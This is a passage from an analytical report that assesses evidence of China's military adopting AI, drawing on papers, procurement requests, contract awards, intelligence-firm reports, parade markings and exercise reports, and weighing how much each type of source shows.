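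In July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of the papers. The review's main finding was widespread "distillation", which means using a powerful model's outputs to train a smaller one that can run without a large data centre. This appeals to militaries because the smaller model can work on a drone that has lost contact with its base.

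One paper described something fairly close to practical use. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware, the sort of computer a unit might carry, during simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The paper that used GPT-3.5's code summaries came from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit, whose members are closer to the eventual users than most authors are. Neither paper is enough to show that a unit relies on the model in its daily work.

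In 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers had built on a model from the American company Meta. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers had used 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of language models.

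A wider range of documents helps. For a follow-up in November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters used more than 300 items, including papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. A job advertisement for someone to maintain a system would be better evidence that an organisation uses it than a paper about its design. However, the review covered Chinese organisations in general, not just the military.

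### What the PLA asks for and buys

Procurement records come from the customer, so they can show demand for a system as well as supply. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for work. They found that the requests covered every area of warfare and emphasized countering American strengths. Many were for ways to detect US ships and submarines, so the PLA does want the kind of technology Meng's team was working on. It also wants AI to help commanders make decisions, partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers, which fits the reasons behind the AI commander.

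A request is evidence of what the PLA lacks as well as what it may soon have. Most of these requests had small budgets and timelines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but they had no access to classified requests. The documents have since gone offline, so outsiders can't easily check the quotations.

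It can be hard to find out whether a military tender led to a purchase. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs to scout for threats and clear explosives. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not tell whether anyone had fulfilled it. State media had published pictures of armed robot dogs in Chinese military drills, but those pictures don't show that the PLA bought any through the tender.

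Contract awards answer part of that question. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. State companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA were still the leading suppliers, but companies with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts. The number of awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. (That is an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give 16%.)

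The 2,090 awards with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which might pay for software or a prototype but not a fleet of aircraft. CETC, the parent of Zhang's radar institute, was among the three state companies with the most contracts. This shows that CETC sells AI to the PLA, but not that the PLA has bought the radar.

A contract award shows that a supplier won an order, but not that the product arrived or worked. The data also leave out classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues note that winning a public contract can lead to invitation-only ones, so the public records may stop just as a system gets closer to service.

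Recorded Future's 2025 report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence used papers, patents and procurement records to support claims of different strength. Articles and papers showed that the PLA was interested in the technology, and patent applications showed that it had designed methods and systems. From procurement records, Recorded Future concluded only that the PLA had "likely" acquired the technology for intelligence work.

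Among hundreds of probable references to generative AI, Recorded Future found only three likely instances of the PLA or the defence industry buying it, or trying to buy it, for intelligence. Another 15 were plausible, but the documents gave too little detail to be sure. Of the three, only an early-warning system for infectious disease had a published bidding result. The other two were a notice from an organisation that wanted a data service and a tender from a shipbuilding institute. Recorded Future was also suspicious of suppliers' claims, because suppliers have a reason to exaggerate how well their tools work. It left open how far the PLA would use generative AI in intelligence.

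### Signs of use by units

Markings on displayed equipment can suggest that it has reached a unit. After the September 2025 parade in Beijing, Janes noticed that two new combat drones had similar serial numbers, which suggested that both belonged to the same unidentified drone unit. A serial number is better evidence of delivery than a journal paper, though someone could paint one on a prototype for a parade.

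Reports of exercises can show more than most journal papers, because they describe what a unit did. Wong, in *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship’s magnetic field*, drew on state media reports that the navy had used AI for the first time in a degaussing exercise, carried out by a navy support team. Degaussing reduces a ship's magnetic field, so that sea mines and magnetic sensors are less likely to detect it. According to the reports, efficiency rose by 60%. But the figure comes from state media, and the caption to the state broadcaster's photograph describes a "degaussing simulation" on board the frigate Yantai.
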